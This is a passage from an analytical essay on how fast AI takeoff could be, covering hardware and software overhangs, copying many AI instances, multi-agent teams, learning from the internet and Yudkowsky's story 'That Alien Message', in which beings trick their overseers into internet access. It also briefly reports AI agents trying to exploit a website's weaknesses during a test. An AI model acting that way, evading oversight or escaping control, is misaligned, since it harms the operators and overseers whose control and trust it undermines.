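The same essay also considers the opposite case, in which human programmers write more efficient code than the biological process that wires the brain. An AI might then reach human-equivalent ability with a tenth of a brain's computing power. This AI would have little waste to eliminate, and he thought it might stall at human level for up to ten years. He added that until an AI could advance technology itself, the total computing power available to it would grow only over months, at the computer industry's ordinary pace.

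In this argument, a badly written AI program counterintuitively leads to a faster takeoff than a well-written one, because it has more room for improvement. Similarly, a household that heats its rooms with the windows open can cut its bill right away by closing them.

This version of the argument depends on recursive self-improvement, because the surplus appears only after the AI has made itself about a hundred times more efficient, and an AI that can do that quickly is already well into recursive self-improvement. Human engineers could do the work instead, but they have usually needed years. According to a 2010 report by American presidential advisers, computers solved one standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better methods a factor of 43,000. Even that large gain from software amounts to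 only about one doubling a year for fifteen years.

### Would the software come late?

The argument for a takeoff lasting days or hours is stronger when it rests on computing power that already exists, because the AI does not have to improve itself first. It does require the software to arrive long after computers are powerful enough to run it, and to need only a small part of the hardware that exists by then. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, reported that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, there might be enough hardware to run AIs far faster than human speed by the time somebody designed the software.

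The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) had come close to the opposite view in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. A computer running a million instructions a second could follow a white line in a video image, and one running a hundred million could follow a road. He expected a billion to allow a rough sense of three-dimensional space.

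Moravec estimated how much computing power a human mind would need by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about a hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion, a tenth of the estimate Erdil later used. Moravec predicted that cheap computers would reach 100 trillion instructions a second in the 2020s.

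His forecast still allows for a surplus of computing power. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what a person can do. Human-like machines would make economic sense, he thought, only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. At that price, twenty million dollars would buy the equivalent of 20,000 brains.

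Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, turned this disagreement into a prediction about takeoff speed. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), they examined the argument that cheap hardware would bring the right software within two decades, and so human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg explained their conclusions in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

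If hardware limits AI, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little left over for a second copy or a faster version, so the takeoff will at first go no faster than the hardware grows. If software limits AI, hardware will pass the necessary level and keep growing while researchers search for the right program. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg concluded that AI would arrive either early and gradually or late and suddenly, and that it was hard to argue coherently for "a late but smooth singularity".

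The surplus grows with the delay. If the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every eighteen months, a program that comes ten years late has available about a hundred times as much as it needs, and one that comes twenty years late has about 10,000 times as much, the figure in Yudkowsky's example.

Shulman and Sandberg found some evidence that software was the obstacle. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, computer vision and the use of large datasets, but in many fields the link between hardware and progress was weak. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg thought this was because AI needs rare insights, and because experiments take time and have to be done one after another. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat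 1,000 people working for ten.

That explanation also counts against a fast takeoff. If adding researchers doesn't produce the insights sooner, adding thousands of copies of a human-level AI may not either. Copies that thought faster than people would have an advantage, but their experiments would still take time. So the more firmly someone believes that AI needs rare insights and slow experiments, the more surplus computing power they should expect, and the less they should expect it to speed up research.

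### The clusters of 2025 and 2026

AI in the 2020s has developed more as Moravec described. The leading systems learn from enormous amounts of data and improve with more computing power, and developers train them on the largest clusters they can get. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the size of the largest AI data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024 to mid-2026. Software has therefore used new hardware about as fast as companies could install it.

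The remaining surplus is far smaller than the one Yudkowsky imagined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from 100,000 two years earlier. That was 10% to 15% of the AI computing power then in operation. The five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. If OpenAI had obtained every other AI chip in the world, its computing power would have become seven to ten times as large. By the fourth-root rule, a tenfold increase would shorten Yudkowsky's fifty years to 28.

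Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose what people see on social media were using much of the remaining computing power, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. An AI that tried to rent enough chips for a hard takeoff would have to outbid all of them. At OpenAI's recent growth of about fourfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take between six and seven years.

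Theft is more realistic than it was in 2008, since AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website during an outside test in October 2026, though they reached no private data. The tenfold figure leaves out ordinary computers, but these would be a poor substitute for a cluster because the links between them are slow. Yudkowsky allowed for this kind of penalty in 1998.

The surplus may also be shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and theirs grows a third faster than the total. They would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI also estimates that the chips sold each quarter provide about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, down from about six times in 2023.

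Efficiency has changed much faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen about thirteenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this is six times the rate at which computing has become cheaper, so most of the saving must come from something other than cheaper chips.

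The cost of a given level of AI performance falls at very different rates on different tasks. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, picked out Epoch AI's example of a science test on which a score of 75% cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, a newer model got about the same score for a twenty-fifth of a cent a question, a roughly 725-fold fall. That is more than eightyfold a year, which is far from typical. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual fall at between fivefold and tenfold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on another.

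These savings free hardware through better software, as Yudkowsky imagined in 1998. At thirteenfold a year, a hundredfold saving takes about 22 months. But developers use the freed hardware for larger models, longer reasoning and more users, so it does not accumulate unused.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the cluster that trained a model can run a great many copies. This surplus is now larger than ever. Moravec foresaw it in 1998, when he described factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would train programs for makers to copy into many robots. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. Capacity for running agents is also growing faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*,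 reports that this capacity grew 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for computing power.

The overhang may be much larger if the brain is a fair guide to how much computing power a mind needs. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, an H100 matches ten brains, so OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 would match 17 million brains. Yet when Epoch AI tested six models, including the two it ranked highest, on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. Either Moravec's estimate is much too low, or today's programs still use hardware far less well than the brain does.

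In the second case, the argument of the 2000s could still prove right. Somebody might find a program that needs only as much computing power as a brain, and the clusters to run millions of copies of it would already exist. Even without such a program, two more years of efficiency gains at the recent rate would let existing hardware do 169 times as much work. If an AI found those gains in a week, its owners would get the same increase without buying chips. Engineers have so far needed months for each tenfold gain, and the amount of available hardware does not determine whether an AI could find one in a day.

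## Copying an AI and running many instances

Spare hardware speeds up a takeoff only if an AI can use it, and the simplest way to use it is to run more copies of the same program, called instances. Each new human engineer takes about twenty-five years to raise and train, but a trained AI is a file that can be copied with all its skills. If the file holds a trillion numbers of one byte each, a data-centre link carrying 100 billion bits a second can send it to another machine in 80 seconds. The first AI able to do an engineer's job could therefore become a large workforce within hours, provided there were enough machines to run the copies.

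Hanson expected copying to transform the whole economy over a few years. Shulman argued that it could let a single project complete a takeoff in weeks. Yudkowsky also expected a fast takeoff, but he thought that an account based on copying left out almost everything interesting about such a takeoff.

### Emulated brains

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considered copying minds that nobody had designed, which he called "uploads". An upload, or emulation, is a software model of one person's brain, which engineers would build by recording the brain's cells and the connections between them. Hanson thought uploads might arrive before AI because their makers would not need to understand how thinking works, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

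Copies of an emulation would need no childhood or training, so they would be "immediately ready to become productive members of society". Hanson expected their number to grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, if somebody paid the factories. His example was a contract lawyer willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn a tolerable living. One such lawyer could push contract lawyers' wages down to the lowest she would accept, and a large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of her.

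He also saw reasons for delay. People learn most of a job from their colleagues, and the first emulations would have colleagues who worked at human speed. Copies of one person would also tend to think alike, which would be a disadvantage in creative work.

In "Emulations Go Foom", one of the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected, Hanson doubted that the first successful project would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He thought regulators and customers might take months or years to accept emulated workers, and he expected the world economy to settle into a much faster rate of growth after that. A few months earlier, in a post that Yudkowsky quoted in 2013, he had estimated that the transition would take a few years at most and that the economy would then double in a week to a month, instead of about fifteen years.

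An economy that doubles every month grows about a thousandfold in ten months. Hanson took his figures from earlier jumps in growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. Copying AIs could let an economy keep up this pace, because a company could turn money into skilled workers almost as fast as it could buy computers.

Shulman answered the same day with a guest post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He argued that once running a copy of one of the project's own engineers becomes cheaper than hiring a person, the project can grow as fast as it can get hardware. It could run emulations of its best engineers at high speed to fill gaps in their knowledge, then replace a few thousand engineers of mixed ability with millions of copies of them. A government could provide the hardware by handing over its server farms. A private firm could earn the money for it by selling music, books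 and computer games online without revealing who had made them.

Shulman put this into an equation in which the project adds h × e researcher-years each year, where h is the amount of hardware and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As research accumulates, e rises. Shulman wrote that steady doubling would require a very specific relation between accumulated research and e, and that ten times as much hardware would then produce "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

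His equation supports a weaker conclusion. Because h multiplies the whole right-hand side, a project with ten times the hardware makes the same efficiency gains ten times as fast. If efficiency was doubling every year, it now doubles every five weeks and continues at that pace. If each doubling was taking 1.4 times as long as the one before, that ratio stays the same, although every doubling is shorter. Copying does not change how much each year of research raises efficiency, which determines whether growth accelerates or slows.

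Hanson mostly questioned whether one project could pull ahead. He pointed out that rivals with money could also invest in research, and he doubted that copies would stay united, since even twins fight. Shulman later disagreed about unity, arguing in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

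### One budget for number and speed

However loyal the copies are, they need hardware. If running one copy at human speed takes c units of hardware, then N copies at v times human speed take N × v × c units, and this cannot exceed the total available, H:

N × v × c ≤ H

A cluster that can run a million copies at human speed could instead run ten thousand at a hundred times human speed, but running all million at that speed would require a hundred times the hardware.

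Shulman's scenarios needed a great deal of hardware. In a comment to Hanson, he imagined researchers who study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than people. He asked whether they could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. They would do 83 million years of thinking in that month, but they would need as much hardware as a billion emulations running at human speed.

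James Miller, another guest contributor, imagined the opposite outcome from the same technology. A group might spend $300 million renting $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours to prove that one emulation worked. The emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. A single copy running at human speed would then need $30 billion of hardware, and nobody could afford a workforce of them. Miller expected people to see the change coming for years, while governments spent trillions racing to make emulations cheaper.

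### A hundred thousand instances

Large language models allow a better estimate, because the machines that train a model can afterwards run it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (a number stored in the model) and each token of text, while running the model takes about two. Training takes more operations because the computer first runs the model on the text and then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes twice as many operations as the first pass.

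Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, then uses the same machines to run it for another 100 days. Running the model takes a third as much computation per token as training it, so the machines can produce 45 trillion tokens in that time, or about 5.2 million a second. That is enough for roughly 100,000 instances producing 50 tokens a second each.

In this calculation, the number of instances does not depend on the size of the model. A model ten times as large would need ten times the hardware to train in 100 days, and that hardware would run the same number of instances of the larger model.

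In the earlier programming example, an AI writing 50 tokens a second finished a three-hour job in 43 minutes. If 100,000 instances worked at that pace around the clock and as well as a person, they would do the work of about 1.8 million people working forty hours a week. The developer could instead run fewer, faster instances, but at 2,500 tokens a second each, the same budget allows only about 2,000.

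The true number of instances might be several times higher or lower than these figures, but it would still far exceed the staff of any AI company. The calculation leaves out the time chips spend fetching data from memory when generating text, and the computation needed to read long documents and look back over them. On the other hand, developers now also train models by having them attempt many problems, which requires larger clusters than the rule of thumb implies, and those clusters could run more instances. To run this many, the developer would also have to stop using those machines to serve customers and train its next model.

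### Many minds or one large one

In 2002, Yudkowsky argued that an AI project might never choose to divide its hardware among several AIs. He listed "agglomerativity" among the likely advantages of AIs, meaning that they could join together in ways that people cannot. Two AIs might exchange thoughts, memories and skills in the form in which they store them, instead of putting everything into words, which would blur the difference between a group and an individual. People solve difficult problems in teams, he argued, because they cannot use one big human instead. Six humans have a fair advantage over one, but one human has "a tremendous advantage relative to six chimpanzees".

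In "Hard Takeoff" he made the same point by comparing four chimpanzees with one human, whose brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. He added that a thousand scientists who talk to one another and have together read every paper in a field are not like one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned this into a ranking in which more minds help least, larger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most. He drew partly on computer science, where one fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse is not always true. Splitting a processor into ten parts that can exchange only a little information never improves its performance, and on many problems makes it considerably worse.

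In response to a draft, Hanson said that leaving larger and faster minds out of his model did not mean he thought their effects were negligible. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson limited himself to emulations because there was plenty of data about how human minds work and no solid basis for estimating what a redesigned mind could do.

The chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yudkowsky himself thought that most of the difference between a human and a chimpanzee lies in how the brain works, with size playing a smaller part. The comparison therefore supports the case for better design much more than the case for larger minds. Copying may be the least powerful of these methods, but a project that had just built its first human-level AI would already know how to do it. The project would still have to discover how to make a larger or better AI.

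Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 chess game that Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and accepted that this weakened the example considerably. He also noted that most of the voters were not masters and that they could not copy skills from one another, as AIs probably could. The team was therefore a very different opponent from several thousand copies of Kasparov.

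### Dividing up research

Even copies of an excellent researcher may duplicate one another's work, because identical minds facing the same problem tend to try the same ideas. If 1,000 copies each pick at random from 1,000 equally promising ideas, they will cover only about 632 of them, and fewer if they share the same favourites. A coordinator can avoid this loss by assigning each copy a different idea.

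Research steps that depend on one another are harder to speed up. Nobody could have invented the transistor before electricity was discovered. Yudkowsky observed that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, presumably because each generation builds on discoveries from the one before. The table shows how long a year of research would take with a thousand times as many researchers if some of the work can be divided perfectly and the rest has to happen in sequence.

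| Share of the work that must happen in sequence | Time for one year's progress |
|---|---|
| None | 9 hours |
| 1% | 4 days |
| 10% | 37 days |
| 50% | 6 months |

If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, a thousand times the staff makes the project only about ten times as fast, and a million times the staff would barely improve on that.

How much of this applies to AIs depends on why human research scales badly. Yudkowsky believed that the number of scientists had grown enormously while real progress had stayed roughly constant. He wrote that if problems get harder as fast as fields add people, or if discoveries have to come one after another, AIs that expanded onto new hardware would scale little better than people do. But copies of an AI might avoid the problem if the reason is that old scientists refuse to change their minds, or that each organisation has room for only a few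 people who feel that their work matters. Yudkowsky leaned towards these less flattering explanations, though he acknowledged that the sociology of science was not his field. His preferred explanations give some support to the copying argument, which he played down.

### Teams of AI agents

Since about 2023, developers have been able to put several AI agents to work on one task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. The study tested 260 combinations of task, team structure and model. It kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same, so each team had to divide among its members the computing power that a single agent had to itself. This is close to a direct test of Yudkowsky's claim that one mind makes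 better use of a given amount of hardware than several.

Whether a team of agents did better than a single agent depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, the best kind of team scored 9.2% higher. On a game-planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead.

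Kim and colleagues also measured how mistakes spread. Agents that worked separately and then pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to their results. It explained only about 37% of the variation in scores but identified the best agent structure for 87% of the cases held back to test it.

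Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the size of the team instead. They gave eight web-development tasks, such as building an online shop or a library system, to teams of 1 to 32 agents with fixed roles, all running the same model. The number of tokens each agent used fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose again, while the total kept growing. The rise suggests that beyond about eight members, coordination took up more and more of each agent's effort. However, using fewer tokens per agent doesn't necessarily mean that a team built a better website.

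Part of the reason is that the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs, 32 agents form 496, and 100,000 agents form about five billion. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried a structure in which most communication passes through a coordinator. It performed about as well as other systems and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer to finish because agents had to wait. That delay is a difficulty for the argument that running many copies of an AI would make takeoff fast.

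Neither experiment tested a workforce close to the one the copying argument describes. The first held computing power fixed, whereas a developer that filled a training cluster with copies would add a great deal of it, and the largest team in the second had 32 agents. Many of those copies could also work on separate questions with little communication. The planning results still matter because the agents did worse on work that can't be divided among copies.

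### A single jump

Where the hardware already exists, copying is an independent reason to expect a fast takeoff, since anyone can check that programs copy quickly and that a training cluster can run many instances. Filling the available machines with copies takes minutes or hours.

That rate applies only until the machines are full. To double the workforce again, the developer needs twice as many chips or a program that runs on half as many. At the recent rates described earlier, OpenAI's stock of chips doubles about every six months, and the cost of a given level of performance halves in a little over three months. The copies might shorten those times by doing the research themselves, but how much depends on the returns on self-improvement. Copying alone increases the amount of research suddenly once, after which research grows as fast as hardware and efficiency allow.

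The increase may also be less sudden than arguments from 2008 assumed, in which a project had no artificial workers one day and millions the next. Developers in 2026 already run very large numbers of instances, and each new model replaces one that was nearly as good. A jump could still come when people are no longer needed. As long as people have to do a tenth of the work at their own speed, no number of copies can make a project more than ten times as fast. An AI that took over that last tenth would remove the limit, even if it was only slightly more capable than its predecessor.

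## Learning everything on the internet

Another argument for a fast takeoff is that an AI could learn quickly by reading the internet. Copying an AI adds labour but no knowledge, because every copy starts with what the original knew, so the AI would have to get new knowledge some other way. People have written down much of what they know, and a great deal of it is online, where a machine can read it far faster than a person can. An AI that reached human level on Monday might have learned medicine, law and chemistry by Friday, while a person needs years to learn any one of them.

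The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "content overhang" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term refers to ready-made material, such as the internet, that becomes available to an AI once it is about as capable as a person. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It thinks faster and remembers more than an adult but knows much less, so overall it is roughly human-level. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress, and then it knows far more than any human.

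### Few early statements

Explicit versions of this argument from the 2000s are rare. In a 2001 book, Yudkowsky listed self-improvement, extra computing power and the speed of transistors as reasons why AIs might quickly pass the human level, followed only by "other reasons". He also advised designers not to assume that an AI would need any experience of the real world while it was redesigning itself. An AI that didn't need such experience could take off without reading anything.

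The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss (2006) described people who expected a singularity within twenty-four hours of an AI reaching a "ready-to-learn state". He described the jump as self-improvement, although the phrase suggests a machine that advances by studying. Voss himself expected a takeoff of months, because of practical limits on how fast anyone can improve hardware and redesign systems.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post "Hard Takeoff", one reader doubted that an AI could sit in a cellar and think up a theory of everything with hardly any input. Another asked why it could not use the internet. The first replied that the internet would give it only existing knowledge, and that it would still have to test its own hypotheses, as physicists do with particle accelerators.

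After discussing spare computing power in his post, Yudkowsky mentioned a subtler overhang, the "human failure to use our gathered experimental data efficiently", but did not elaborate. This claim is different from the one about reading speed. An AI could read much faster than people without learning more from each document, or it could find things people had missed in the same documents without reading any faster.

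### How long the reading takes

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. A person reading five tokens a second without stopping would need 95,000 years to finish.

| Reader | Time to read 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| One person, without breaks | 95,000 years |
| One AI at 2,500 tokens a second | 190 years |
| One AI a million times faster than a person | 35 days |
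| A thousand such AIs, sharing the text | 50 minutes |

Only the last row fits a takeoff of hours. In that case, each AI would have only a thousandth of the knowledge, and the AIs would still have to combine what they had learned.

Developers already do this when they train a language model. Many chips each process a different portion of text and calculate how to adjust the model. They then average their adjustments, update the model and move on to the next portion. At the training pace assumed earlier, 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, a cluster processes 1.7 million tokens a second, about 350,000 times as fast as a person reads. This is close to the speeds imagined in the 2000s, although it comes from many chips working in parallel.

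The averaging has to happen in sequence, so adding chips can shorten the process only so far. If each update covers 16 million tokens, the whole collection takes about 940,000 updates, or one every nine seconds for 100 days. To finish in a day, the cluster would have to make an update every tenth of a second or use a hundred times as much text for each. Beyond a certain point, adding text to each update teaches the model little more.

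But the argument is strongest if the AI learns from books as well as people do. It would not need 15 trillion tokens then, because most of the internet is repetitive. Ten thousand textbooks of 100,000 words each would cover every academic field in some depth, and they total only 1.3 billion tokens. One AI reading 2,500 tokens a second, a speed already possible, would finish them in six days, and a hundred sharing the work would take an hour and a half.

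Remembering the books is harder. Many language models of the mid-2020s can hold about a million tokens in context, equivalent to seven or eight of these textbooks. To retain more, a model needs further training or searchable notes. Bostrom similarly wrote that there is little use in reading a library if you have forgotten the aardvark by the time you reach the abalone.

### Cyc and the missing ingredient

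Reading speed is useful only to a machine that understands what it reads, and no machine of the 2000s understood much. Douglas Lenat's explanation was that programs learn slowly because they start with so little knowledge. He drew this conclusion from Eurisko, a program he had built, which made promising discoveries but stalled once it had exhausted its initial rules.

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, a talk from the mid-2000s, he argued that computers make "fine idiot savants" but lack the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share. His team wrote these out as statements in a formal language. He expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would ask questions, read and learn for itself.

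Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson defended the project in a December 2008 post called "I Heart Cyc". Lenat had concluded from his work on Eurisko that researchers overrate architecture, the basic design of a mind, and Hanson argued that anyone who admired Eurisko as much as Yudkowsky did should take that conclusion seriously. If Lenat was right, a brilliant new design would not make an AI take off, because the AI would still have to acquire an enormous amount of knowledge.

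Yudkowsky replied by comparing Cyc to a chimpanzee, whose brain has much the same layout as a human one and is far more sophisticated than Cyc. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is-capital-of" and "France" in the right order, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. On this view, Cyc's statements, like the chimpanzee's signs, meant something only to the people who read them.

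Another participant used the board game Go to make the same point. Hundreds of books of Go problems could turn a keen beginner into a strong amateur, yet even with those books available, no programmer had produced a program that played at that level. So programmers lacked a way to use the information. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength from the rules alone, without studying human games.

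A third commenter addressed a standard criticism of Cyc, that its words were only suggestive labels. If you replace the words in "the cat is on the mat" with code numbers, the sentence could just as well be about a dog under a sofa. The commenter answered that more statements narrow the possibilities. A statement describing the shape of the creature's pupils would rule out a dog, and with enough statements only one reading fits them all. Codebreakers rely on the same principle, because a long enough coded message has only one sensible solution.

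Hanson also predicted that AIs able to use Cyc's tidy statements would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. But language models learned from ordinary writing by repeatedly predicting the next token, and their developers did not need Cyc. The models learned what "cat" means largely from the words that appear around it, much as the commenter had suggested.

Lenat was right that an AI needs a vast store of knowledge, but people did not have to enter it by hand. The machine also needed a better way of learning, as Yudkowsky said, but the method that worked is fairly simple, and most of a language model's ability lies in the numbers it has learned. A reader who argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on "Hard Takeoff" had guessed that the code of a working AI would be fairly small and that the mind itself would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients.

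### The reading came before human-level ability

Bostrom's content overhang depended on the AI reaching human level without having had access to all this material, or without having been able to digest it. In *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 online discussion of his chapter, one participant wondered how there could be a fast-reading, human-level machine that had not already read most of the internet while it was learning to read. Somebody trying to build such a machine would use every easy source of improvement along the way. Another participant thought the overhang had probably been used up already and noted that it could be used only once.

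*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with reducing future suffering, further argued that a machine that reads like a six-year-old would presumably come before one that reads like a ten-year-old, and that the earlier machine's owners would already have had it read the internet. Companies deploy products as soon as they show modest gains, because waiting would let a competitor get ahead.

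A participant in the 2014 discussion replied that perhaps machines below some threshold cannot read at all, and the right method does nothing until it suddenly works. But the participant also saw that the threshold would then be what makes the takeoff sudden. Someone would have to explain why the threshold exists, and the amount of text online doesn't explain that.

Language models showed that the critics were right. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens during its training in 2020, which would take a person 1,900 years to read, yet it was far below human level at most work. Later models read much more and improved gradually. They learned to understand text by reading it, so they had already read a great deal by the time they could read well. Models can now also search the web and read an article minutes after it appears, so new material does not build up unread.

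The Center on Long-Term Risk's second objection was that humanity as a whole has already written and read the internet without becoming powerful as these scenarios describe. This is less convincing, since no single person has read more than a tiny fraction of it, and one mind that knew every field might see connections that specialists miss. But the essay also quotes Hanson's observation that schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so extra years of schooling eventually add less and less. An AI would likewise learn more from its first million books than from its second million.

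### More from the same data

Even if AIs have already read most of the available text, they could still improve suddenly by understanding it better. Yudkowsky argued in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), that people learn only a tiny part of what they could from their data.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. They stop after about six weeks, when the flickers have encoded 4,194,304 binary digits, or half a megabyte. The digits form a picture. Physicists and codebreakers study it for ten years and arrive at two leading theories, one of which is that it shows objects in five-dimensional space.

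A second picture arrives and rules out the rival theory. The objects have moved slightly, so the physicists start working out laws of motion. A third picture, ten years later, shows how the motion is changing and forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. The senders turn out to be rather dim beings running humanity's universe on a computer. People eventually trick the senders into giving them internet access, learn more from a handful of the senders' physics papers than the senders had, and send instructions to laboratories that build molecular machines. All this takes half a billion years for humanity but three days for the senders.

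Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might still favor Newton's simpler theory.

He was answering people who said that a limited amount of data can support only a limited number of conclusions. He agreed there is a limit but thought it was extremely high. One binary digit, or bit, can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so forty perfectly informative bits could pick out one theory from a trillion equally likely ones. Half a megabyte contains more than four million bits. Solomonoff induction, the method that reaches this limit, tests every theory a computer could express and favours the simplest, but it needs infinite computing power.

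At thirty frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres by the third frame. Over that distance, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than the width of an atom, which is too small for any webcam to detect. By thought alone, the superintelligence could list general relativity as a possibility, because its mathematics is elegant, but the frames would give it no evidence for the theory. Readers made similar objections, and one added that the people in the story could interpret the pictures only because they had grown up in a world with many other things to learn from.

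Yudkowsky rejected one piece of supposed evidence for his claim, a computer program that had found physical laws in measurements. He called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The researchers had programmed it to look for quantities that stay constant, which was bound to help in that experiment.

The story also assumes an immense amount of thinking. If a million of its people work on each picture for ten years, they spend ten million years of thought on half a megabyte of data. A single mind running a million times faster than a person would need ten years to do as much thinking. For half a billion years to pass in three days, humanity must think about sixty billion times as fast as the senders. The story makes it plausible that a superhuman mind could learn a great deal from little data, but it does not explain how a human-level AI would become such a mind.

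### Children and language models

Existing AIs are poor at learning from little data. By common estimates, a child has heard no more than about 100 million words by thirteen. Llama 3's training text contained roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways, because a child also learns by seeing and touching, evolution has shaped the brain for the task, and the model also learns facts about thousands of subjects that no child has heard of.

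Even so, the gap suggests that a much better way of learning is possible, and this is the best surviving form of the argument. If somebody found a method that learned from text as efficiently as a child does, the text would already be available. A cluster reading 1.7 million tokens a second would get through a childhood's worth of words in 77 seconds, provided the new method needed no more computation per token. But the fast learning would begin only after the discovery, and the amount of text online doesn't indicate how long the discovery will take. If the AI has to make the discovery itself, the argument becomes one about self-improvement.

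### What remains unread

Some public text is still unused. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, though the true figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use up the supply between 2026 and 2032 if they kept increasing their training data at the same pace. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate. Developers tend to use the most informative text first, so models will probably learn less per page from the rest.

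Private writing is a larger source. Emails, company files, laboratory notebooks and medical records contain a great deal that nobody has published. An AI with access to a firm's files could learn in an afternoon what a new employee learns in a year, but it would have to get permission or break in to read each new collection. It would also find little about skills that people teach by demonstration, such as how an experienced technician gets an unreliable machine to work.

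Other knowledge does not exist yet. An AI that had read every medical paper could guess better than any doctor whether a new drug would work, but somebody would still have to run a trial to find out.

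## Faster computers designing faster computers

Chip designers have made computers faster at a fairly steady pace for decades, and an AI would think faster on a faster computer. If AIs took over the design work, each new generation of chips would speed up the designers of the next one. This process could keep accelerating, whereas copying an AI or having it read a library helps only once.

Yudkowsky opened an early web essay, "Staring into the Singularity", with this argument. In *Sites*, the mailing-list message that announced the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that its main aim was to emphasize how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, so the timing argument only introduced the subject. He kept this opening through several revisions, and in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) still began by asking what happens "when computer-based AIs are doing the research".

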